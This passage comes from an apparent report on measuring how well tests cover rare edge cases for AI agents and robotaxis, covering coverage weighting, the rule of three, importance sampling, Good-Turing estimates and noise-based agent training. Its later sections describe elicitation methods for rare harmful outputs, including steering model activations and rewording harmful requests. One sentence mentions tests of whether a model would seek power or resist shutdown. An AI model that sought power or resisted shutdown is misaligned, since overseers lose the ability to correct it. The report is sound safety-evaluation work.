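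The most detailed measurement concerns skills, which are written instructions that an agent can load for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) examined SkillsBench, a benchmark with 87 tasks and 202 associated skills. A language model turned the skills into rules, each with a condition and an expected action, and people checked and corrected them. For example, an agent that adds calculated values to a spreadsheet should use Excel formulas. The final list had 4,283 rules.

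A run covers a rule if the rule's condition arises, giving the agent a chance to break the rule. The spreadsheet rule, for example, requires the agent to use a formula when it adds a calculated value. If the agent never adds a calculated value, the run doesn't cover the rule. If it adds one with a formula, the run covers the rule and the agent passes. If it calculates the value in another program and pastes in the answer, the run still covers the rule, but the agent fails.

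Tan and colleagues ran five combinations of agent software and model three times each.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed | Rules covered |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 52.9% | 38.7% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.2% | 45.5% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0% | 43.7% |

An average run covered less than half of the rules, although the five combinations together probably covered more. Even successful runs covered only 50 to 61 percent. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow the whole skill.

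The tasks were the same in every row, so the differences in coverage come from the agents or from measurement error. Agents that take different routes through a task encounter different conditions, so a developer who measures coverage with one agent can't assume that coverage will be the same for the next version.

A language model labelled whether each run covered each rule. In a sample of 359 cases, its labels matched people's 88.6 percent of the time, while two people's labels matched each other 98.1 percent of the time. The differences of a few points between agents are therefore less reliable than the finding that much of each skill went untested.

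Developers can also use these results to find untested rules, which need new tasks, and rules that agents break, which may need clearer instructions. Tan and colleagues rewrote skills to emphasise rules that agents had broken in failed tasks, and the agents then completed an average of 16 percent of those tasks. Agents vary from run to run, so they might have completed some of these tasks on another attempt without the rewrite.

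*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) looked at the software around the language model, especially the points where the program's next step depends on the model's output. Existing tests did best on checks that enforce a policy, but they tried every outcome for only 15 of 30 such checks. Coverage was worse where a test had to recreate a situation that develops over time or where the inputs were open-ended, and many edge cases in long conversations involve both.

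*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes combining five kinds of coverage, such as the share of tools and the share of supported language models that the tests include. It multiplies the five shares and takes the fifth root. If four shares are 100 percent and one is zero, the result is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 80 percent. This makes a complete gap hard to overlook, but the single figure doesn't show which kind of coverage is missing.

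All of these measures take their lists from something developers already have, such as written instructions, program code or a set of tools. They can show that nobody tested a refund rule, but not that customers often ask for something no rule mentions.

### Weighting by frequency and severity

A plain percentage counts every situation equally, although some happen more often or do more harm. A developer can give each situation a weight and divide the total weight of the covered situations by the total weight of all situations on the list. One sensible weight is frequency multiplied by the harm a failure would cause.

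Suppose a shop has listed five edge cases and its synthetic environment contains the first three.

| Situation | Cases per 100,000 episodes | Harm if the agent fails | Weight | In the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer changes their mind halfway | 2,000 | £5 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Replacement item is out of stock | 1,000 | £4 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Parcel went to the wrong house | 100 | £40 | 4,000 | Yes |
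| Refund confirmation gets lost | 50 | £40 | 2,000 | No |
| Impostor tries to take over an account | 10 | £2,000 | 20,000 | No |

The environment contains three of the five situations, so its unweighted coverage is 60 percent. Coverage rises to 98 percent when the situations are weighted by frequency alone, because the missing two are so rare, but falls to 45 percent when they are weighted by both frequency and harm.

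The last figure is the most useful for deciding what to add, but it depends heavily on uncertain estimates. If an account takeover costs £500 instead of £2,000, coverage rises to 72 percent. A company with few records of fraud can't tell which figure is right, so it should report the range. Money is also a poor measure of some harms. A robotaxi company shouldn't let good coverage of minor delays make up for leaving out school buses, so it can separately require coverage of every known situation that could kill someone.

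With frequency weights, developers can also simulate rare events often without overstating how common they are. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) studied drivers who cut in front of a driverless car. They sorted these drivers' behaviour into eight categories by speed, distance and time to a possible collision, then searched for the behaviour most likely to cause a dangerous event and simulated it more often.

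Their method, importance sampling, weights each simulated event by p/q, where p is its probability in ordinary traffic and q is its probability in the simulation. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 lane changes, but a simulator produces one in every ten. Each simulated cut-in then has a weight of 0.001. If the car crashes in 2 percent of them, the estimated rate in ordinary traffic is one such crash in 500,000 lane changes.

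Sarkar and Czarnecki report that their approach was about 10,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic and waiting for rare events. It still needs a realistic estimate of p and a simulator that can produce every kind of event that matters. If q is zero for an event, the event is never sampled, so weighting cannot account for it.

### A high percentage on a poor list

Removing the impostor case from the shop's list would raise the shop's weighted coverage from 45 to 90 percent with no new tests. A company might leave such a case out unintentionally, because nobody writing the list had thought about fraud.

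The same problem arises when one team writes both the list and the environment. Agent World Model builds each environment from ten tasks, so the environment covers those ten by construction, which doesn't show whether it covers any others.

Some researchers measure coverage by which parts of a neural network a set of tests activates. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that increasing this coverage does not reliably find more defects, so it evaluates a set of tests by the failures it exposes. A good check for a synthetic environment is whether it includes the failures that agents have had in real use.

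### Forty real failures

To make this comparison, a developer needs a record of real failures that nobody used to build the environment. Otherwise the environment will contain those failures because someone put them there. One simple approach is to use only incidents that happened after the environment was built.

For each incident, two people independently decide whether the environment can produce the situation. If it can, the developer puts the version of the agent that failed into that situation and runs it several times. If a newer version were used and didn't fail, the developer couldn't tell whether the agent had improved or the environment was inaccurate. Someone then reads the failed episodes to check that the agent made the same mistake as in the incident, for the same reason.

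Suppose a company has 40 incidents. Its environment contains 22 of the situations, and the agent's original failure appears in 9 of them.

| Result | Incidents | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Situation missing | 18 | Add it |
| Situation present, but no matching failure | 13 | Run it more often and compare its details with the real incident |
| Failure reproduced | 9 | Keep it as a test for future versions |

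The environment covers 22 of the 40 incidents, or 55 percent. It reproduces 9 of those 22, or 41 percent, which is 22.5 percent of all 40. The company could therefore have caught fewer than a quarter of these failures in testing, even though its environment contained more than half of the situations.

Some of the 13 unmatched incidents may be unmatched only by chance. If the agent fails in a situation one time in 20, there is a 60 percent chance that ten runs will show no failure. It would take about 60 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

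Forty incidents also give only a rough estimate. If they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 40 to 69 percent for coverage and from about 12 to 38 percent for the share of failures reproduced. Real incident records are not random samples, because they contain more of the failures that customers notice and report. They may miss partial answers that look plausible, and they leave out rare situations that the agent handled well.

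People may disagree about whether an environment contains a given situation. Under a loose definition, an environment with a stopped school bus contains the Austin incident, but a stricter definition also requires a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer. The method of judging can also affect the result. *Generalizing Test Cases for Comprehensive Test Scenario Coverage* (2026) measured how well automatically generated tests covered 989 scenarios in ordinary software. Coverage was 77.3 percent on a measure that gave credit for partial matches, and 73.4 percent when a language model had to answer yes or no.

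The 18 missing situations may be the most valuable result, because they show what is wrong with the list. If several involve customers acting for a relative, the developer may have forgotten a value or a whole factor. If every condition in a missing situation was already on the list, the tests lacked that combination of them. Once the developer adds these incidents, they are no longer an independent check, so the next comparison needs new ones.

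Public reports make this kind of comparison easier for robotaxis than for most software agents. Little published work seems to compare a language-model agent's test environment with independent incidents in this way.

### Present or accurate?

Coverage measures whether a situation is in the environment, and fidelity measures whether the simulated version behaves like the real one. In the example, the 18 missing situations are a coverage problem, while at least some of the other 13 probably reflect poor fidelity. Reporting only the 55 percent figure would hide the fidelity problem.

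Whether a problem is one of fidelity or coverage depends on how finely the list divides situations. If a shop lists "payment service times out", an environment with any timeout covers it. But as MCP-Injector shows, a simulated timeout may always occur before the tool has done anything, whereas a real one may occur after the payment has gone through. If the shop lists timeouts before and after payment as separate situations, the fidelity problem becomes a coverage gap that a program can count. Developers can't keep dividing situations forever, because real conversations are all unique and no situation on an extremely detailed list would occur twice.

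When the list groups several situations under one entry, developers need to compare simulated and real behaviour directly. The User-Sim Index does this for customers, for example by comparing how often simulated and real ones are polite. A high score is not evidence of coverage, because a simulator could imitate ordinary customers perfectly and never produce a fraudster.

Reproducing failures isn't enough to show fidelity, because an environment that made every task impossible would reproduce all 40. The developer should also take some rare situations that the agent handled well in real use and check that it handles them well in simulation.

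## What can be said about edge cases nobody has listed?

A coverage percentage leaves out unlisted situations, but developers can still estimate how often new ones will turn up and how much harm they might cause, without knowing what they are.

### The rule of three

If an agent completes n independent test episodes without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. This is the rule of three. An agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing all n episodes without a failure, and this chance drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n.

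After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. A shop with 100,000 conversations a day could have up to 300 failures a day at that rate. If the test had contained one failure, the limit would be about 0.47 percent. These limits include failures in situations that nobody listed, as long as the test episodes are a random sample of real customer conversations.

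In 2016, the research institute RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in October 2025, this would take about 2.6 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

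Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. Waymo's cars drove that distance in two weeks.

### Measuring a rare failure rate

The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. A developer has to see some failures to estimate the rate. Sarkar and Czarnecki give the variance of the estimate as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the failure rate and N is the number of independent trials. When p is small, the standard error as a share of p is therefore about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. The accuracy of the estimate thus depends on how many failures the test produces. With 100 failures, the standard error is about 10 percent of the rate.

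If an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, it takes a million episodes on average to produce 100 failures. Estimating the failure rate to within 10 percent of its value, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 3.8 million. This is feasible with a fast simulator, since 100 computers each running one episode a minute would finish a million in a week, but not with human participants.

### Drawing rare cases more often

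Importance sampling, which Sarkar and Czarnecki used to study dangerous cut-ins, needs far fewer trials because it simulates rare conditions more often and reweights the results. Suppose a payment confirmation gets lost in 1 refund in 1,000, and the agent then pays twice in 10 percent of those cases, or 1 refund in 10,000 overall. If the developer makes every simulated refund lose its confirmation, 900 refunds will produce about 90 double payments, which is enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value. Reaching the same precision by simulating ordinary refunds would take about a million trials. Multiplying the simulated rate by 0.001 gives the rate in ordinary use.

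If confirmations really get lost in one refund in 500, the estimate will be half what it should be, and more simulations won't reveal the mistake. The 900 refunds may also miss double payments that have another cause, so importance sampling is much better at measuring a suspected danger than at finding an unsuspected one.

It also becomes unreliable in complicated simulations. Liu and Feng point out that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most driving tests of this kind covered short scenes with few road users. The weights of separate events multiply, so a scene with 20 random events that are each twice as likely in the simulation as on the road has a weight of about one in a million. A scene with more ordinary events may have a weight near 1, so a few such scenes can dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues tackled this problem in a 2023 *Nature*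 paper by training the surrounding simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations at selected moments and otherwise drive normally.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) have since applied importance sampling to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed why a single attempt per question is a poor test, by putting 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when it answered each one 10,000 times.

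To estimate the rates of such rare answers from fewer samples, they altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The rarest estimates are hard to check because the comparison used 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which would contain only about one harmful answer at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

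The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original produces, the weights for those failures become very large and the estimate can collapse. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling only from the original model and periodically shifting effort towards half-finished answers that look more likely to end in a failure.

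Angell and colleagues tested single questions, not agents that hold conversations and use tools. They suggest extending the method to such agents by adding a simulated user and multiplying the weights from each turn. This could bring back the same difficulty that arises with long driving scenes, and the estimate would be only as good as the simulated user.

### How often will something new turn up?

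In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate the missing mass, the chance that the next session will be of a new kind, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of sessions observed and f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. If a company sorts 10,000 customer sessions by kind and finds 120 kinds that appeared only once, it should expect about 1.2 percent of future sessions to be of a kind it hasn't seen.

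This works because any of the 10,000 sessions could have arrived last. That session would have been new only if no other session was of the same kind, which is true of 120 of the 10,000.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on this estimate's error from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. For N independent observations from the same distribution, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) with probability at least 1 − γ. For 10,000 sessions and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 5.1 percentage points, so it guarantees only that the missing mass is below about 6.3 percent. The bound is much larger than the usual error because it has to hold for every possible mix of kinds.

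A missing mass of 1.2 percent could consist of 120 unseen kinds that each occur once in 10,000 sessions, or 12,000 kinds that each occur once in a million. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen kinds with a formula called Chao1, roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. If 40 kinds appeared twice, the company should expect at least 180 unseen kinds. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a calculation of this type in which statisticians used the rare words in Shakespeare's works to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used.

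### Good-Turing in software testing

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these ecological methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software millions of generated inputs to find crashes. He treated each path through the code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer tested the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
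| Routes that appeared exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new route | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of routes found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

No test input crashed the library. Any undiscovered crash would be on an undiscovered route, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it takes a new route. A tester who has found no crashes can use this limit to decide whether to continue.

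The estimated number of routes was less stable. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 routes, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. One likely reason is that the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that looked promising, rather than sampling at random, so its discoveries come in bursts. Early in the same run, Böhme's method forecast that the share of code tested would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 percent within five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 percent.

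Testers can rarely check such estimates because nobody knows how many routes a real program has. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing the estimators on artificial programs where that number is known.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A model that answers billions of queries will receive some that are much more dangerous than any in its test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme-value theory to try to predict how dangerous the worst query will be. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

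Jones and colleagues start with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every answer in a test is harmless, some queries are more likely than others to produce that behaviour. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Theory suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

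In a hypothetical test with 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is roughly what to expect from the worst of 100 queries, and the highest is what to expect from the worst of 1,000.

| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 | 10^−2.67 |
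| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 | 10^−1.78 |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 queries would learn that a deployment with 100,000 queries could include one that fails once in 60 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the query-set sizes and models they tried for this task. Their method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72 percent of the time.

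The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so if 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error this large may not change a decision about whether to release a model. But a developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the inaccurate ones.

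Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with freely written answers, the method was right three times out of four about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. It also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

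The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions, but checking this would require billions of test queries. They also acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

There is little later evidence. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests, had a language model reword each one 25 times, and split the results at random. Risk estimates from 30 percent of the rewordings predicted the worst cases in the other 70 percent well. But both groups contained rewordings of the same requests, and the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, which made the task much easier than predicting what millions of new users will ask. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

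### Trials that depend on one another

These methods are simplest when trials are independent, but test episodes often aren't. Suppose a developer runs 50 tasks 20 times each and sees no failures in 1,000 episodes. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 episodes provide about as much information as 95 independent ones, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Interacting agents can also become dependent on one another, and a shared cause can affect many episodes at once, as Waymo's construction-zone incidents suggest.

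Statisticians can partly allow for this. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates its uncertainty by resampling blocks of consecutive results, which keeps neighbouring results together. The paper calls this a practical mitigation, not a perfect fix. When testing an agent, the simplest precaution is to count tasks, days or customers instead of episodes.

### Users and agents that change

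A clean record applies to the version of the agent that produced it. Waymo would need 2.6 years to drive 275 million miles at its 2025 pace. It would release many updates in that time, and any of them could introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 software did with school buses. Strictly, the count should start again after each update, but in practice a company has to argue that the earlier miles are still evidence about the new version.

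Customers' questions also change over time, and a shop's records from October contain few about unwanted Christmas presents. People who want to misuse an agent adapt to its defences. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its Good-Turing estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer efficiency are similar to the tester's or lower. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source.

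Even small changes in wording can affect how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19 percent. A failure rate measured for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the rate when a customer phrases the request differently.

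A company can check whether its customers have changed by comparing its forecast with new sessions. If the missing mass was 1.2 percent, about 12 of the next 1,000 sessions should be of a new kind. If 40 are, the old sessions no longer represent the new ones, or the staff have started sorting sessions differently.

### What counts as a kind?

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass depends on how finely people divide sessions into kinds. It is 100 percent if every conversation counts as its own kind, because each kind then appears only once, and zero if every conversation counts as a "customer request".

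*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. It measures the share of situations whose kind has fewer than a chosen number of examples. This share was fairly low when the kinds were 14 activities. Dividing the same data by the sensor's tilt as well gave 44 kinds, and dividing it again by how vigorously the person moved gave 78. The share rose as the number of kinds increased.

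They also report that about 95 percent of cases in a set of 275 hospital admissions had a diagnosis with fewer than five examples. In a set that small, a diagnosis must account for nearly 2 percent of admissions to reach five. The figure therefore reflects the small sample and the detailed diagnosis codes as much as any danger to patients.

Deciding which requests count as the same kind is harder when they are written in ordinary language. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases as separate kinds inflates the number of kinds that appear once, which raises the estimated missing mass. Merging too many requests lowers the estimate and can hide edge cases, as when a program classifies "my parcel went to the wrong house" as an ordinary return. A sensible rule is to separate two sessions only if the agent should handle them differently. Even then,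 the missing mass measures how often requests are of a new kind, not how often the agent fails, since an agent may handle a new kind of request well and fail at a familiar one.

### A sample from the simulator

Statistics from a synthetic environment describe only that environment. Suppose a developer runs each of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks 100 times and treats each task as a kind. Every kind appears 100 times and none appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. This correctly predicts that the next τ-bench task will be a familiar one, but it doesn't measure how likely the next real customer is to make an unfamiliar request.

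Similarly, Böhme notes that his fuzzing estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files, so they exclude crashes that need other inputs. When episodes come from a simulator, the rule of three and extreme-value forecasts cover only events that the simulator can produce.

Good-Turing estimates are therefore most useful for records of real sessions. A company with such records can also take a random sample and count the sessions of a kind its synthetic environment cannot produce. If there are 30 in a sample of 1,000, the environment misses about 3 percent of real sessions. Neither the Good-Turing estimate nor this count covers customers who gave up before contacting the agent, or uses the company has not yet allowed.

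### When fixing failures hardly helps

Fixing every failure that testing finds may not make an agent much safer. If 1,000 kinds of failure are equally rare and equally harmful, fixing one removes 0.1 percent of the risk, and halving the risk requires fixing 500.

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary driverless cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average and completes a billion miles of testing.

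| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds that appear in testing | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those kinds | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

Both cars have the same failure rate before the fixes, but the Good-Turing estimate can show which one a company has. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises in testing. Almost none of car A's are of a kind that appears only once, compared with about 99 percent of car B's. A developer who keeps finding new kinds of failure should expect little from fixing them one at a time. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a heavy tail of surprises, meaning a very large number of rare kinds that together make up much of the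 risk, could keep a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from working.

Real failures are unlikely to be equally rare, and the first few fixes usually deal with the common ones. The tail may also be shorter than it looks. The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes a similar argument about an insurance company, and one reader objects that real tails end somewhere, because a company can't lose more than the value of everything it insures. That limits the size of a loss, but it doesn't limit the number of ways a loss can happen.

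The argument is weakest where one change fixes many kinds of failure. A payment service that recognises repeated requests prevents double refunds whether a timeout, a crash or an impatient customer caused the repeat. An agent that asks for help when it is unsure may avoid failures that nobody has imagined. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of robotaxi safety, but says the industry needs to take its effectiveness seriously.

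A company can test this kind of safeguard without listing the situations that trigger it. If remote assistants make no errors on a random sample of 3,000 real requests, the rule of three puts their error rate below about 0.1 percent, whatever mix of situations led to the requests. The sample would have to include busy periods such as the San Francisco power cut, and it would miss cases where a car should have asked for help but didn't.

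## Does training on edge cases prepare agents for new ones?

If an agent's failures come in thousands of rare kinds, each fix removes little of the risk. Training on edge cases would be much more useful if learning to handle some of them also prepared an agent for others.

### What a fair test looks like

To find out whether training prepares an agent for new edge cases, developers have to leave entire types of problem out of training and then test the agent on them. Testing it on new examples of a familiar type is not enough. An agent that has practised with timeouts in the order lookup will probably cope better with timeouts in the refund tool, but that doesn't show whether it would notice a stale stock count.

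A careful experiment needs three versions of the agent. Suppose the version with ordinary training handles lost refund confirmations correctly in 20 percent of episodes, a version also trained on lost confirmations does so in 60 percent, and a version trained on every listed fault except this one does so in 30 percent. Training on the other faults then added 10 percentage points, a quarter of the 40-point gain from direct training. Developers can repeat this for each fault and average the results. The average is probably an optimistic estimate for unlisted faults, because faults on one team's list tend to resemble one another.

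The result also depends on how finely the developers divide the faults. A reply that breaks off halfway is barely a new kind of fault for an agent that has trained on replies with missing fields. The experiment is most useful when the left-out fault requires a response that the agent has never had to give.

### Domain randomisation in robotics

The best-known attempt to prepare an agent through varied practice comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to locate objects on a table using only simulated images, then tested them on photographs from a real webcam. They made the simulated images varied instead of realistic. They gave every surface random colours or patterns, moved the lights, added up to ten other objects to the table, and shifted the camera by a few centimetres. They hypothesised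 that, with enough variation, the network would process the real table as one more version of the simulation.

On 480 photographs, the networks located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated images. The photographs showed cables and tape on the floor, so the networks could handle at least one harmless kind of clutter that was missing from the simulation they were trained on. Some errors were much larger than the average. For a partly hidden tetrahedron, the mean error over 20 photographs was 3.2 cm, with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm.

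Later researchers randomised physical properties as well as appearance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes this work, including a version that gradually makes the simulated environments harder. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually start by calibrating the simulator against the real system, so that the random variations include the real conditions. But developers can vary only the properties they think of. Tobin and colleagues, for example, kept the table at one height, so their networks were not trained on a higher one.

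*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes an image as o(x, e), where x stands for the properties that matter to the decision and e for those that don't. Training on many random values of e encourages the network to ignore e, which is useful for wallpaper and lighting. Edge cases are a problem for this method because they call for different behaviour, so whatever makes them edge cases belongs in x.

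If a shop randomised an order's delivery status in training but always rewarded the agent for processing an ordinary return, the agent would learn to ignore the one detail that distinguishes a parcel delivered to the wrong house. For a language-model agent, developers can safely randomise the customer's wording, the names of tools and the order of search results. If they randomise faults or policies, they also have to reward the right response to each one.

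### Training with noisy users and tools

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents in a method called NoisyAgent. A separate language model adds noise in two ways. Before an episode, it rewrites the simulated user's instructions so that the user is ambiguous, changes their needs or adds irrelevant details. During the episode, it turns some tool replies into errors, cuts them short, inserts wrong information or pads them with unnecessary text. The task's goal stays the same so that the agent can still reach it.

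The agent attempts each task many times. At first, all the attempts are free of noise. The training program then adds noise to some attempts and tracks how much higher the success rate is in clean attempts than in noisy ones. When this gap falls below 5 percentage points, the program makes the noise harder and adds it to more attempts, up to half of them.

As in group relative policy optimisation, NoisyAgent scores each attempt against others at the same task, but it compares clean attempts only with clean ones and noisy attempts only with noisy ones. This gives the agent more credit for succeeding under difficult conditions. If the agent succeeds in 80 percent of clean attempts and 20 percent of noisy ones, a clean success has an advantage of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5, and a noisy success has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2. In a single group with equal numbers of clean and noisy attempts, both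 would have an advantage of 1.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on six types of task, including shop, airline and food delivery requests. The table shows the average of the six scores. The researchers used the same learning algorithm to train the models with and without noise.

| Model | Training | Clean tests | Noisy tests | Share lost to noise |
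|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | Without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

Training without noise produced more than half of the total improvement on the noisy tests. These agents had become better at the tasks in general, but they still lost about a quarter of their score to noise. Training with noise reduced that loss to about 15 percent and slightly improved scores on the tests without noise.

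The amount of noise in training matters. On noisy food delivery tasks, the smaller model scored 21.5 percent after training with the full method and 20 percent when the difficulty of the training noise stayed constant. It scored 16 percent after training without noise, but only 13.3 percent when every training attempt was noisy. A developer who fills an environment with faults could therefore end up with a worse agent than one who leaves them out.

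In one noisy shop task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. The untrained model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the returns. The NoisyAgent version completed both returns. In 23 shop tasks, only the NoisyAgent version succeeded, and in 78 percent of those the untrained model had gathered the necessary information but failed to take the final action. Because the comparison model had no agent training, ordinary training might also have fixed some of these failures.

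### Was the test noise new?

Most of the test noise was of the same kinds as the training noise. The noisy tests come from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares eight authors with the NoisyAgent paper.

| | Kinds of noise in the test | Match in training |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous, inconsistent or redundant instructions | Yes |
| User | Drifting off topic; probing the limits of the agent's knowledge | No clear match |
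| Tool | Failures; incomplete, wrong, misleading or redundant replies | Yes |

An appendix to the NoisyAgent paper also lists "out-of-scope" user behaviour in training, which may overlap with the two unmatched kinds. The published scores combine all the kinds, so readers can't tell whether the agent improved on those two. The test tasks may also have been familiar to the agent. The main text describes training on newly generated tasks, but the appendix lists τ²-bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks AgentNoiseBench builds its noisy tests on.

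NoisyAgent is good evidence that agents can learn to handle kinds of trouble they have practised, but it provides very little evidence about how they handle unfamiliar kinds. Because the method tries to keep every task possible, it also doesn't train agents to report that a task can't be done.

### Practice in an imagined environment

Some researchers have replaced the environment's code with a language model that predicts what each tool would return. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) do this with a system called Simia. Starting from about 5,000 example episodes of airline and shop tasks, language models wrote 90,000 new ones, including the customers' messages, the agent's actions and the tools' replies, without running any tools.

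Training on these episodes raised Qwen2.5-32B's average on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench from 36.9 to 58.9 percent, above GPT-4o's 54.2 percent. The gain came only partly from having more episodes. When the researchers trained a smaller model on the same number of either imagined or original episodes, the imagined ones worked about as well on two sets of benchmarks and better on τ²-bench.

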